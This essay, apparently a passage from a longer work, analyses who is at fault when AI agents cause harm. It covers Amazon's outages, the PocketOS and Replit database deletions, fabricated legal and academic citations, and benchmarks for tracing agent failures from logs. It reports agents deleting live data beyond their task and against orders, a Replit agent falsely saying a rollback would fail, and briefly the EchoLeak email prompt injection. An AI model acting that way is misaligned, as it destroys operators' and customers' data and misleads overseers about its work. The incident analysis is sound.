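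Amazon is right that the same issue "could occur" with any tool, but the outage may still have been more likely with some tools than with others. To judge the agent's part, we have to imagine a person or another tool doing the same work with the same permissions.

Conventional software can cause outages too. In October 2025 a 15-hour AWS outage disrupted Snapchat, Venmo and other services, and Engadget reports that Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software. That failure was more serious than the one in December, and the explanation did not involve an AI agent. But a conventional program deletes an environment either because someone told it to, in which case "user error" makes sense, or because it has a bug, in which case most people would blame the program, as Amazon did in October.

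The other comparison is with a competent engineer who has the same permissions and the same problem to fix. Suppose, with invented figures, that we count how many live environments each would delete in 10,000 repair jobs:

| Who does the repair | Narrow role | Broad role |
|---|---|---|
| Competent engineer | 0 | 1 |
| AI agent | 0 | 10 |

With the agent and the broad role together, there are ten deletions. Narrowing the role would prevent all ten, so Amazon could truthfully say that none of them would have happened without the misconfigured permissions. Replacing the agent with the engineer would prevent nine, so a critic could truthfully say that most of them would not have happened without the AI. The Shapley value, which averages what each factor adds over both possible orders, divides the ten like this:

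$$\text{role} = \frac{1 + 10}{2} = 5.5 \qquad \text{agent} = \frac{9 + 0}{2} = 4.5$$

If the agent deleted environments only as often as the engineer, its share of the fault would be zero, and "user error, not AI error" would be right.

The table also shows that the danger of the broad role depends on who uses it, since it leads to one deletion when engineers use it and ten when agents do. A company could reasonably tolerate a loose permission for years among careful staff, then find it dangerous once agents used it. Speed makes this worse, because an agent that is as careful as an engineer but does ten times as many jobs will still delete ten times as many environments.

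Amazon did not publish any such rates. The closest public evidence is about code quality. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) cites a December 2025 report by CodeRabbit, a code review firm, on 470 proposed changes to open-source software. AI-authored code had about 1.7 times as many issues as human-written code. Coding agents have improved since then, and the report is weak evidence of how often an agent with broad permissions would delete a live system. Without better figures, Amazon's verdict is possible but unproven, and the case for narrower permissions is strong whichever side is right.

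### The deleted reference to AI

Amazon had a similar argument the following month about its shopping site. The site had four serious incidents in one week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). One of them, on 5 March, shut shoppers out of the checkout for six hours. *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* (Canadian Occupational Safety) puts the reported loss that day at 6.3 million orders.

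An internal document for a weekly operations meeting cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but somebody removed the reference before the meeting. Nolan credits the broadcaster CNBC with reporting the deletion, and Roytburg writes that the *Financial Times* saw both versions.

Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon said the cause was still unrelated to AI, because its systems had let a user error have a broader impact than it should have.

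The deletion could have an innocent reason. At Google, senior engineers review the first draft of a postmortem, and a good reviewer will remove a cause that the evidence does not support. Someone may instead have removed the reference to AI-assisted changes because it was embarrassing. The two versions show only that somebody at Amazon once thought these changes were part of the problem. A revision history that gave a reason for the edit would be much more useful.

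Roytburg reports other evidence for the original wording. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, told staff that best practices and safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established. But his comment was about the company's practices and does not connect AI to any particular outage.

Amazon's denial also covers less than the deleted phrase did, so both could be accurate. An engineer who asks an AI tool for advice and then makes the change by hand has made an AI-assisted change without any AI-written code. The original document also described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, while Amazon's reply was about outages in a single week.

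In the incident that did involve AI, the false information seems to have come from the old wiki page. The tool passed it on, the engineer acted on it, and the company's systems let the damage spread. Amazon chose the last of these as the cause. The best argument for not counting the AI tool as a cause is that an engineer who read the page directly might have made the same mistake. But the page may have shown signs of its age that the tool's answer omitted. It would help to know whether the answer linked to the page and whether the engineer opened the link.

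Reporters had good reason to suspect AI errors in the other outages that week, given the December outage and the internal document. Amazon's own review found several unrelated operational problems, with no AI tools involved. If the review was correct, improving a model to prevent a repeat would have wasted engineers' time. But Amazon did not explain in its statement what had caused these outages, so outsiders have to take its word that AI was not to blame. Amazon would have been more convincing if it had identified each faulty change and who or what had written it.

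Amazon's repairs also don't show whether a person or a model made the mistakes, since stricter review of every critical change makes sense in either case. According to internal documents described by Canadian Occupational Safety, Amazon introduced stricter reviews and more documentation for 90 days on about 335 critical systems. The company denied that it had brought in new approval rules for engineers who use AI.

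### Two deleted databases

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental firms use to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's live database. The agent was part of Cursor, a coding tool, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it ran into a problem with credentials. To fix this, it deleted a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

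The next morning, customers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, replied for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* and accepted some of the criticism. Crane and Abdelwahab disagreed most clearly about permissions. The agent had used a token (a stored access key) that Crane had created to manage web domains but that gave access to the whole account. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited. Abdelwahab wrote that narrower tokens existed, but that Railway's process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious.

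Both descriptions seem partly right. Abdelwahab lists tokens that cover a single project or environment, but none designed only for managing domains. Even a token limited to the live project might have allowed the agent to delete that project's data, so Crane's choice of token may have mattered less than it first appears.

The programming interface that the agent used made the deletion worse because it deleted volumes immediately. A customer who deleted a volume from Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. Railway has since added the same delay to the programming interface.

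The data was more recoverable than Crane thought. Railway kept the customer's backups in the same volume as the data, and Crane could find no other copy less than three months old, but Railway also kept disaster backups elsewhere. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive, Jake Cooper, connecting with Crane. By then more than 30 hours had passed since the deletion. The agent was not responsible for this delay, which caused much of the harm to the rental firms.

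Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" with a full-permission token had called an old part of Railway's interface that lacked the delay. This account covers most of the causes, although "customer AI" suggests that the agent was mainly PocketOS's problem. ABC's report wrongly called Cursor, which is a separate company, "Railway's AI code editor", so a reader could easily have blamed Railway for the agent as well as the interface.

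Crane's account describes failures by Cursor, by Railway and in the backup design, but none by PocketOS. Crane had some excuse for the token, because Railway gave no warning about how much the token could do. Crane had less excuse for the backups, because Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups, though Crane complained that this was buried.

The earlier Replit case involved fewer companies. On Replit, people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying it out in July 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted live data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. SaaStr says Lemkin's instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters.

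The test and live versions of the app shared a single database. SaaStr asked whether this was its own fault and answered that it had never imagined the two would share one. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never be possible. Replit began automatically separating test databases from live ones.

| What contributed | PocketOS, April 2026 | Replit, July 2025 |
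|---|---|---|
| Model | Deleted a volume without being asked to | Changed live data despite repeated orders not to, then wrongly said a rollback would not work |
| Permissions | A token for domain work gave access to the whole account | The agent could change the live database |
| Backups | The customer's backups were in the same volume as the data, but Railway had others elsewhere | Lemkin recovered the data |
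| Vendor's interface | Deletion was immediate, and the choice of token was unclear | Test and live versions shared a database, and there was no planning-only mode |
| Operator | Left a powerful token in a file and kept no recent backup elsewhere | Let the agent work on an app with live business data and relied on written orders |

Replit supplied both the agent and the platform it worked on, so Masad could hardly blame another company. The PocketOS deletion involved a model from Anthropic, an agent from Cursor, a hosting provider and a customer. Crane put off the question of how much responsibility belongs to the model and how much to the product built around it.

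Both operators relied on written instructions, rather than permissions, to restrict their agents. An instruction not to change anything influences what a model does, but the model can still make changes. Crane concluded that companies have to enforce such limits in the systems that receive the agent's commands. This seems right, and it also helps with assigning fault, because if the host's system blocks a deletion or requires a person to confirm it, there will usually be a record of what happened.

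### Why a model's confession is weak evidence

After each deletion, the operator asked the agent to explain what it had done, and the reply read like a confession. Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked and described "a catastrophic failure on my part". Cursor's agent wrote that it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and had broken every principle it had been given. Crane presented this reply as "the agent on the record".

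These texts are poor evidence of why the agents did what they did. A model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible explanation, and an apology that agrees with the accusation is very plausible. Replit's agent also falsely told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's account of the deletion.

Cursor's agent, in its written admission, quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, a system that tracks versions of code. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the agent admitted to breaking a rule that didn't strictly cover what it had done. Railway's record of the deletion request is much better evidence of what the agent did than this admission, but it doesn't show why the agent did it.

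People's explanations need similar care, because they tend to match the speaker's interests. Crane blamed two suppliers, Cooper mentioned the customer's AI first, and Amazon, which sells Kiro, blamed the user. Admissions against the speaker's interests deserve more weight. Masad called his own company's failure unacceptable, and Abdelwahab conceded that Railway's token choices were unclear. Nolan reports another admission from the engineer Alexey Grigorev, who lost years of course data when Anthropic's Claude Code deleted a live system. A setup mistake on a new laptop had led the automation to treat that system as safe to delete. Grigorev wrote that he had "over‑relied on the AI agent" and, by letting it carry out the changes from start to finish, had removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion.

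### Three kinds of factor in the PocketOS deletion

Ezell and colleagues offer a more systematic way to examine such a case by dividing the causes of incidents involving agents into three kinds. System factors are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next, such as its training, standing instructions and scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors are the task, tools and information on a particular occasion. Cognitive errors are the agent's failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice. They use this term only to describe the agent's behaviour, without assuming that it thinks like a person.

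The main system factor in the PocketOS deletion is Cursor's scaffolding. According to Crane, Cursor's documentation described guardrails that can stop commands from altering or destroying live systems. Either the guardrails did not classify this command as destructive, or they were not active in Crane's setup. Which of these happened could be determined from the scaffolding logs and the exact product version. The model's training may also have made it too likely to continue when it should have asked for help, but Crane and Railway published no evidence that could test this.

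The contextual factors are easier to establish, because Crane and Railway agree on most of them. The agent ran into a credential problem, had access to a token far more powerful than its task required, and used an interface that deleted data immediately. Ezell and colleagues list excessive access to tools as a contextual factor. An investigator would want Railway's interface documentation as it stood that day and a record of the account's state before and after the deletion.

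Two cognitive errors seem likely. If the agent's later explanation is accurate, it misunderstood which environment the volume belonged to. It also made a bad decision by deleting the volume when it could have asked Crane what to do. It made no error in carrying out that decision, since the command worked as Railway had designed it to. The best evidence would be the reasoning the model wrote before the deletion. Even that might mislead, because Ezell and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer.

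Some factors fit more than one category. Crane says that the agent had both Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's project rules. Cursor's instructions are part of the system, but PocketOS's rules could count as part of the task. Ezell and colleagues accept such overlaps and suggest using whichever category helps to find a fix. That is sensible for engineers, but in a dispute between Cursor and PocketOS it would matter a good deal who had written the instruction that failed.

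In this framework, cognitive errors are closest to the harm but arise from the system and the context. Investigators who conclude that "the model misunderstood" therefore still have to ask why Cursor's product let the agent act on a misunderstanding and why Railway's interface made the result so hard to undo.

The framework is less useful for explaining the size of the harm. It focuses on why the agent deleted the volume, and none of its categories directly covers backups or how quickly the host responded. For the rental firms, the missing bookings mattered more than the agent's misunderstanding. A full postmortem would also have to cover the recovery.

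### Who hears about an incident, and when

The PocketOS and Replit deletions became public quickly because the customers noticed and posted about them. Railway published its explanation within days. But Amazon says that no customer asked about the Cost Explorer outage, and according to The Decoder the company posted its postmortem internally. The public learned of the AI agent's role two months later, because employees talked to a newspaper.

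Public incidents, like court orders, are therefore poor evidence of how often such errors happen, and they can't show how often "user error" is the right verdict.

Public reports of an incident may leave out the facts needed to assign fault. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could have exposed confidential data through a malicious email. Outside researchers found it and told Microsoft, which fixed it. From the public advisories, Ezell and colleagues could not tell whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the attacker's hidden instructions from a trusted request or had recognized them and complied anyway. These are different errors and may need different repairs. An outsider would need the logs and the model's reasoning to know which error Microsoft had to fix and whether it had fixed it.

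Regulators could demand more. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving AI systems that pose systemic risks. A 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice called for these reports to include the chain of events, as far as the companies could reconstruct it, and a root cause analysis. The reports would go to the authorities, so a customer like Crane might still have to rely on what the companies chose to publish. A 13-hour failure of a tool for tracking cloud spending would probably not be serious enough to report.

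## Counts of fabricated citations in courts and journals

In April 2025 Damien Charlotin, a lawyer who teaches data analysis to law students in Paris, noticed how little data there was on AI hallucinations in court and started a public database of cases. The database held 2,334 cases in late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Demir took the October figure of 2,203 matters, 1,264 of them from 2026, from the same database.

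### How a case gets into the database

Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not normally enough, although the database includes some decisions that discuss an unconfirmed allegation of AI use. It doesn't try to cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court. Charlotin finds cases through referrals and targeted searches, and uses software to extract and tag the details.

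Of the 587 US entries involving lawyers that Vaquill counted in October 2026, only 116 recorded a professional sanction. Others recorded a warning or an order to explain.

Some cases drop out at each stage between a bad brief and the database. Suppose, with invented figures, that lawyers file 1,000 briefs with fabricated citations. Somebody notices 30% of them, judges write about half of those, and Charlotin finds 80% of what the judges write:

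$$1{,}000 \times 0.30 \times 0.50 \times 0.80 = 120$$

If opponents checked more carefully and noticed 60%, the same 1,000 briefs would produce 240 entries. A rising count can therefore mean more fabrication or better checking, and rulings like *Nuvola* give lawyers a reason to check more. Differences between countries are just as hard to interpret. The United States has about two-thirds of the entries, but Charlotin told Robert that his coverage is particularly strong there because court information is more accessible.

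### Whether the problem is shrinking

The database has 462 cases from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 so far from the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools, and he doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem. Matthew Lee, a barrister who keeps a similar list for the UK, expected better technology to largely solve the problem by now, but he admits he was wrong in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

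Charlotin's figures may overstate the fall, because he adds many cases late. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 decisions at the end of December 2025. Demir's figures imply 939 from before 2026, so Charlotin must have added more than 200 older decisions in 2026, an increase of about a third. The count for the third quarter of 2026 would need to grow by only 23% to match the current count for the first quarter.

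Knowing how many filings involve AI would also help. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) cites a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which the AI-generated text flagged by a detector rose about eighteenfold, from roughly 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. Over the same period, US entries involving lawyers rose about ninetyfold, from 4 to 361, by Vaquill's count.

It seems more likely that people became much better at finding and recording fabrications than that lawyers using AI became much more likely to file them. The default ChatGPT models that Liu and colleagues tested fabricated far fewer citations in 2025 than in 2023, and Charlotin had no database until April 2025. This comparison is rough, because detectors make mistakes and a complaint usually cites fewer cases than a brief.

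The kind of error may also be changing. In 933 of the 2,203 matters, somebody cited a real authority for something it does not support. Looking up the case name won't reveal this error, so the database probably misses more of these errors than invented cases. If models stopped inventing cases but kept misdescribing real ones, the count would fall faster than the number of errors.

### Who files them

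In Vaquill's count, 885 US entries involve people representing themselves and 587 involve lawyers, so self-represented people account for about 60% of the two groups combined. Liu and colleagues write that the self-represented share has risen every year, but it was already 58% in October 2025, when the database had 160 such cases and 114 involving lawyers. In the UK, Lee provisionally attributes 64% of 100 entries to people without a lawyer and 18% to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear.

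These figures don't show which group makes more mistakes, as Lee points out. To know that, we would need to know how many filings each group makes and how often judges mention the errors. A judge may write a long order about a lawyer's fake case but not mention one from a person without a lawyer. But a self-represented person often faces a professional opponent who can look up the citations.

The 114 lawyer cases come from *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, a study by Riana Pfefferkorn at Stanford. Pfefferkorn took US orders from June 2023 to October 2025 and looked up the size of the firms involved, which the database does not record. Of 129 firms and government offices, 90% were either lawyers practising alone (65) or firms of 2 to 25 lawyers (51).

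How surprising the 90% figure is depends on the share of all briefs that small firms file. If they filed 80%, a brief from a small firm would be 2.25 times as likely to end up in the sample as one from a larger firm. If they filed half, it would be nine times as likely. Even a large difference could come from checking, because lawyers at big firms might get as many invented cases from their chatbots but have more colleagues to catch them before filing.

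### The missing tool names

Only 34 of Pfefferkorn's 114 cases identified the AI tool, and 18 of those involved ChatGPT. Vaquill's later, larger count identifies the tool even less often. Of its 587 US entries involving lawyers, 321 list the tool as "Implied" and 145 as "Unidentified". Only 117 name one, including about 57 that name ChatGPT or a GPT model and 14 that name Claude.

We can't tell which tool is involved most often, because 466 entries don't name one. ChatGPT's share would be 10% if none of those entries involved it and 89% if all of them did. Claude's share could be anywhere from 2% to 82%. The named cases may also not be typical, because the names often come from lawyers trying to explain themselves, and a lawyer who used a respected research product has more reason to mention it than one who used a free chatbot.

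A complete list of names still wouldn't give each product's error rate. If lawyers had used ChatGPT for 100,000 briefs and Claude for 10,000, then 57 bad briefs for ChatGPT and 14 for Claude would make Claude's rate more than twice as high, although ChatGPT appears four times as often. Nobody has published such usage figures for lawyers' briefs. Some lawyers also used several tools, so a product named in the database may not have produced the fabricated citations.

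### Two counts of fabricated references

Fabricated references in research papers are easier to count because researchers can search databases that cover most of the scholarly literature for the titles. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao and colleagues checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host papers before peer review, and from PubMed Central, a collection of published journal articles.

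The researchers searched for each title in two large databases and found 95.1% of them. For the rest, they set aside entries that were not academic works, repaired badly extracted titles and searched Google Scholar. The share of references still unmatched was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose sharply. They attribute only the excess over the earlier level to AI. By August 2025, this excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PMC. If the trend continued to December, these collections gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025.

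Topaz and colleagues (2026) used a stricter method in an audit published in *The Lancet* and summarised by Badalova and Mayr. They checked those references in biomedical papers that came with a DOI or PubMed number. They flagged a reference as suspect if the record for that number did not match the cited details and the title was missing from the major scholarly databases. After further screening, partly by hand, they counted 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers from January 2023 to February 2026. The share of papers containing fabricated references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

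Both studies found a steep rise, but their totals differ greatly. For PMC alone, Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 hallucinated references in August 2025, twice as many in a month as Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years. Much of the gap probably exists because Topaz and colleagues did not check references without identifiers, which made up nearly a quarter of the 125.6 million in the *Lancet* audit. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so fabrications are probably more common among those references than among the rest.

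The larger estimate depends on ordinary errors having stayed at their old level. If they had risen by 0.1 percentage points in PMC for a reason unrelated to AI, that would explain more than a third of the excess there. Zhao and colleagues consider their figures conservative because they checked only whether titles exist. Their estimate is the more useful guide to the scale of the problem, though the *Lancet* figure is safer as a minimum.

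Smaller studies, in which people checked suspicious references by hand, found similar growth. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined 17,842 papers from ACL and two related language technology conferences. It found fabricated references in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025, a rise from 0.28% to 2.59% of papers. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) confirmed 3 hallucinated references at a computing education conference in 2025 and 17 in 2026.

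### From a count to a cause

Zhao and colleagues also found more hallucinated references in papers whose abstracts showed stronger signs of AI writing, and in arXiv subfields where such writing was more common (a correlation of 0.441). This is good evidence that AI caused much of the rise, but weaker evidence that it produced the hallucinated references in any one paper, because an author may use a chatbot to improve the English and get the references elsewhere.

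Papers by one author or a small team had much higher rates than papers by large teams. Last authors on affected papers, who are often the senior ones, also had much less experience, with 62.1% fewer earlier papers on arXiv than comparable authors. Extra co-authors may catch mistakes, or large teams may include more people who know the literature or rely less on AI to find it. We can't tell from these figures whether anyone in these teams checked the references.

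Most affected papers contain only a few bad references among many good ones, which helps them get past reviewers. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent references submitted to arXiv get through its moderation, which is not designed to audit reference lists. They also traced 2,241 bioRxiv papers with unmatched references to their published versions, and 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. The journals could have caught these, but whether they missed a check depends on whether they had asked anyone to look up the references.

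For any single unmatched reference, Zhao and colleagues can give only a probability that it is an AI hallucination. If b is the share of references that went unmatched before language models, and u is the share now, a simple estimate of that probability is

$$p = \frac{u - b}{u}$$

If b were 0.3% and u were 0.6%, p would be one half. An editor who accused an author of using AI for each unmatched reference would then be wrong half the time.

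An author may cite a nonexistent paper without having used AI. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a nonexistent paper, supposedly presented at ACL in 2024, that others had cited. An author who copied that entry was careless not to check the paper but did not invent it. Sakai and colleagues therefore oppose penalising authors immediately. Copied citations also affect the count by Zhao and colleagues, who accept a title as real if Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited it, so their estimate leaves out fabrications that enough people have copied.

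Publishers can also introduce errors after the authors have finished. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors did not seem to match the publisher's records. In 229, the largest group, the printed paper was correct and the publisher's data about it was wrong. Someone who had checked only the data would have blamed the authors for the publisher's mistake.

Counts can therefore show how common fabricated citations are and roughly who files or publishes them, but not which step introduced a particular one.

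### Is it negligent not to use a checker?

If a program could reliably find bad citations, failing to run it would be an obvious missed check. Liu and colleagues tested how close AI models come to finding them reliably. They had identified more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, partly from Charlotin's data. They used such filings to define five kinds of error: nonexistent cases, names that don't match the citation, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and misstated content.

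They then took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, mostly before lawyers had chatbots, and planted errors in half of them. Another 300 entries were statements by language models about what a case had decided, most of them wrong. They used 390 of the 1,300 entries for testing.

With search tools, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, a figure known as its recall (R). Its F1 score, which combines recall with precision (P), the share of warnings that are right, was 55.0%. We can work out the precision from these two numbers:

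$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} \quad\Rightarrow\quad P = \frac{F_1 R}{2R - F_1} = \frac{0.550 \times 0.844}{1.688 - 0.550} \approx 0.41$$

About six in ten of its warnings were therefore false alarms. A newer model, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, running in the company's Claude Code agent, raised far fewer false alarms but also missed more errors:

| Checker | Errors found | Warnings that were right | False alarms per 100 errors in the text |
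|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search tools | 58.2% | 36.9% | about 100 |
| GPT-5 with search tools | 84.4% | 40.8% | about 122 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% | about 20 |

Some false alarms arose because the free case-law database that the models searched lacked 132 of the correct citations in the test. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these as hallucinated, while GPT-5, which searched other sources more often, flagged 25.0%. Stronger models have come out since, and combining models can also help. Demir halved one model's wrong citations by accepting its answer only when a second, specialised model agreed.

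About a quarter of the citations in the full set of excerpts contained errors. A careful lawyer's brief would contain fewer, so a larger share of the warnings would be false alarms. If only one citation in 100 were wrong and Claude Code flagged good and bad citations at the same rates as before, it would raise about 70 warnings per 1,000 citations, of which about six would be right. This assumes that each warning concerns a different citation. Similarly, when Sakai and colleagues' own software flagged a single reference in a paper, the paper contained a fabricated reference only about 5% of the time, compared with 77% when it flagged four or more.

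At five minutes each, checking 70 warnings would still take only about six hours, compared with 83 hours for 1,000 lookups. This could greatly help a judge's clerk who has no time to check everything, although the program would miss about four of the ten errors. It would help a lawyer less, because a lawyer has to verify every citation anyway.

It is easy to call a lawyer negligent for not checking whether a case exists. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for checking AI's legal work, and the lawyer can also search for the case by name. Failing to use an AI checker is harder to condemn, because it is a but-for cause only if the checker would have caught the error and the lawyer would have acted on the warning. GPT-5 with search tools found 95.2% of altered quotations but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers, so running it would have had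 only about an even chance of making a difference for a wrong page number.

Whether a person was negligent should also depend on what they could look up. A Canadian tribunal told a party that checking whether cases exist takes only "a simple search on CanLII", a free database with nearly complete coverage of the country's recent judgments. Liu and colleagues argue that American courts can't assume checking is that easy, because free databases there have gaps and many page numbers are available only in commercial ones. An American without a lawyer may search for a real case, fail to find it, and have no affordable way to tell whether a chatbot made it up.

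## Experiments on tracing failures from logs

To trace a particular error, an investigator needs a record of how the artifact was made. AI agents' work is easier to record than people's, because agents work by exchanging text with models and tools, and software can save that text. The step-by-step record of a run is called a trace. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether AI models can read the trace of a failed run and identify the component and step responsible. The models identify the right component far more often than the right step, and experts often disagree about which step is right.

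### The first benchmark

Zhang and colleagues, whose definition of a decisive error came up earlier, published the Who&When benchmark in 2025. It contains 184 labelled failures from the logs of 127 systems in which several agents work together. Of the failures, 126 come from teams assembled by a program called Captain-Agent, and 58 come from Magentic-One, which has a fixed team. One of Magentic-One's agents, the orchestrator, makes a plan and instructs the others, such as an agent that browses the web. Most of the tasks are questions that take some research, such as when the train that carried the most passengers on a certain day was due to arrive at Pompano Beach.

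Three experts labelled the failures. Each spent 23 to 31 hours and was unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. They then resolved their disagreements by discussion.

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of using a model to find the responsible step:

- **Whole log.** The model reads the entire log and names the agent and the step.
- **Step by step.** The model reads one more step at a time and says whether the mistake has occurred yet. The search stops at the first yes.
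- **Binary search.** The model says which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on until one step is left.

A model that reads the whole log knows how the story ends, but has to find one step in a very long text. Going step by step, it has to judge each action before seeing the consequences, and a single false alarm ends the search. Binary search needs few questions but can't recover from a wrong turn. A log of 32 steps takes five halvings, so a model that chose the correct half 80% of the time (an invented figure) would find the step in only a third of logs:

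$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

The best methods named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2%. Reading the whole log worked better for finding the agent, while going step by step worked better for finding the step. The 14.2% may overstate the methods' ability, because many of the logs are short, which makes the right step easier to guess. In a later comparison by Liao and colleagues, the three methods found the right step in 15.9% to 17.8% of the automatically assembled teams' failures, below the 19.1% expected from random guessing.

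Some of the errors came from the prompts. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the whole-log test on the Magentic-One failures, but numbered the steps in the log and added a short reminder of the instructions that the human experts had followed. GPT-4o's accuracy in identifying the faulty step rose from 6% to 24%. Without the numbers, a model has to count the steps in a long log to give its answer, so some of its earlier errors may just have been miscounts.

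### What a fuller log adds

The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not everything it was given to read. If an agent reports a wrong figure, it may have misread a correct source or copied an incorrect one, and its output looks the same either way. Chen and colleagues judged that at least 21% of the 184 failures could not be reliably attributed from such logs.

Chen and colleagues built their own benchmark, TraceElephant, to fix this. It has 220 failures from 380 runs of Captain-Agent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software. They placed a small program between each system and its language model to save every request and reply. Each step in the trace therefore has the full text the component received, what it wrote and, where available, the raw results from its tools. Each run also comes with "metadata", meaning the task, the agents' roles and prompts,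 their tools, and the system's design and code.

Chen and colleagues then hid parts of the record from the model doing the tracing. The model was GPT-4o, set up so that it could look through the outputs and open individual steps:

| What the model could see | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

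This is the best evidence so far of how much fuller logging helps, because the failures and labels stay the same and only the record changes. The inputs matter most for finding the step. Hiding them lowers accuracy by 11 percentage points and hiding the metadata lowers it by 7, but hiding both lowers it by only 13, so the two must contain some of the same information. For example, the task instructions usually appear in both.

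The paper's headline figure is that full traces improve accuracy "by up to 76%". This is a relative gain, since accuracy rose 13 points, from 17% to 30%. Even with full traces, the model named the wrong step in 70% of failures. The paper also mistakenly describes the effect of removing the information as a 76% "drop", but a fall from 30% to 17% is a drop of 43%.

Early errors are the hardest to find. In Magentic-One's failures, the model found the responsible step 8% of the time when that step was in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. But most of Magentic-One's failures begin early, when the orchestrator makes its plan. A bad plan can look sensible until something that depends on it goes wrong.

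The 30% figure also depends on telling the model the right answer to the task or, for software, whether the tests passed. Without that information, the model found the step in 26% of failures. A judge dealing with a fabricated citation has comparable information, because everyone knows what is wrong with the brief, but a company looking into a vague complaint about bad advice may not.

### Rerunning a failed run

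The natural way to test a suspected step is to correct it and run the system again. TraceElephant includes the software to do this. In Chen and colleagues' version of this test, the model first picks up to three suspect steps from the trace. The system then repeats the run up to a suspect step, receives a changed request that steers it away from the mistake, and continues for three more steps. The model checks whether those steps look right.

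Replay raised accuracy on steps from 30.3% to 33.3%, which means it traced about seven more of the 220 failures to the right step. Accuracy on components barely changed. Chen and colleagues stopped each replay after three steps because chance differences between runs make longer replays hard to interpret. That limit is reasonable, but it means the test shows only whether a correction helped locally, not whether it would have made the run succeed, which is the criterion for a decisive error.

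Ma and colleagues did run the system to the end. They could not use the published Who&When logs because the agents' messages alone are not enough to restore the state of a run, such as which web page was open, so they repeated the tasks and collected new failures. Their method, DoVer, splits a failed run into separate attempts, since a system that gets stuck often makes a new plan and starts over. For each attempt, a model identifies a possible mistake, edits the orchestrator's plan or instruction at that point, and lets the system continue. It does this three times to allow for chance.

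On three sets of research questions, 18% to 28% of the edited runs succeeded. On maths problems with a different system, 49% did. For assigning fault, it matters more how often the reruns settled whether the suspected mistake was real:

| Result of the reruns | Who&When, AssistantBench tasks | Who&When, GAIA tasks | Easier GAIA tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed (at least two of three succeeded) | 15% | 16% | 35% |
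| Partly confirmed (some progress) | 4% | 5% | 13% |
| Refuted | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Inconclusive | 67% | 58% | 29% |

In the Pompano Beach task, the model reading the log attributed the run's failure to the web agent being unable to find a data file. The agent had already opened the file. Given an edited instruction to open it, the agent did so, and the run still failed. Such a refutation can be very useful, because someone with only the log might well have accepted the model's explanation.

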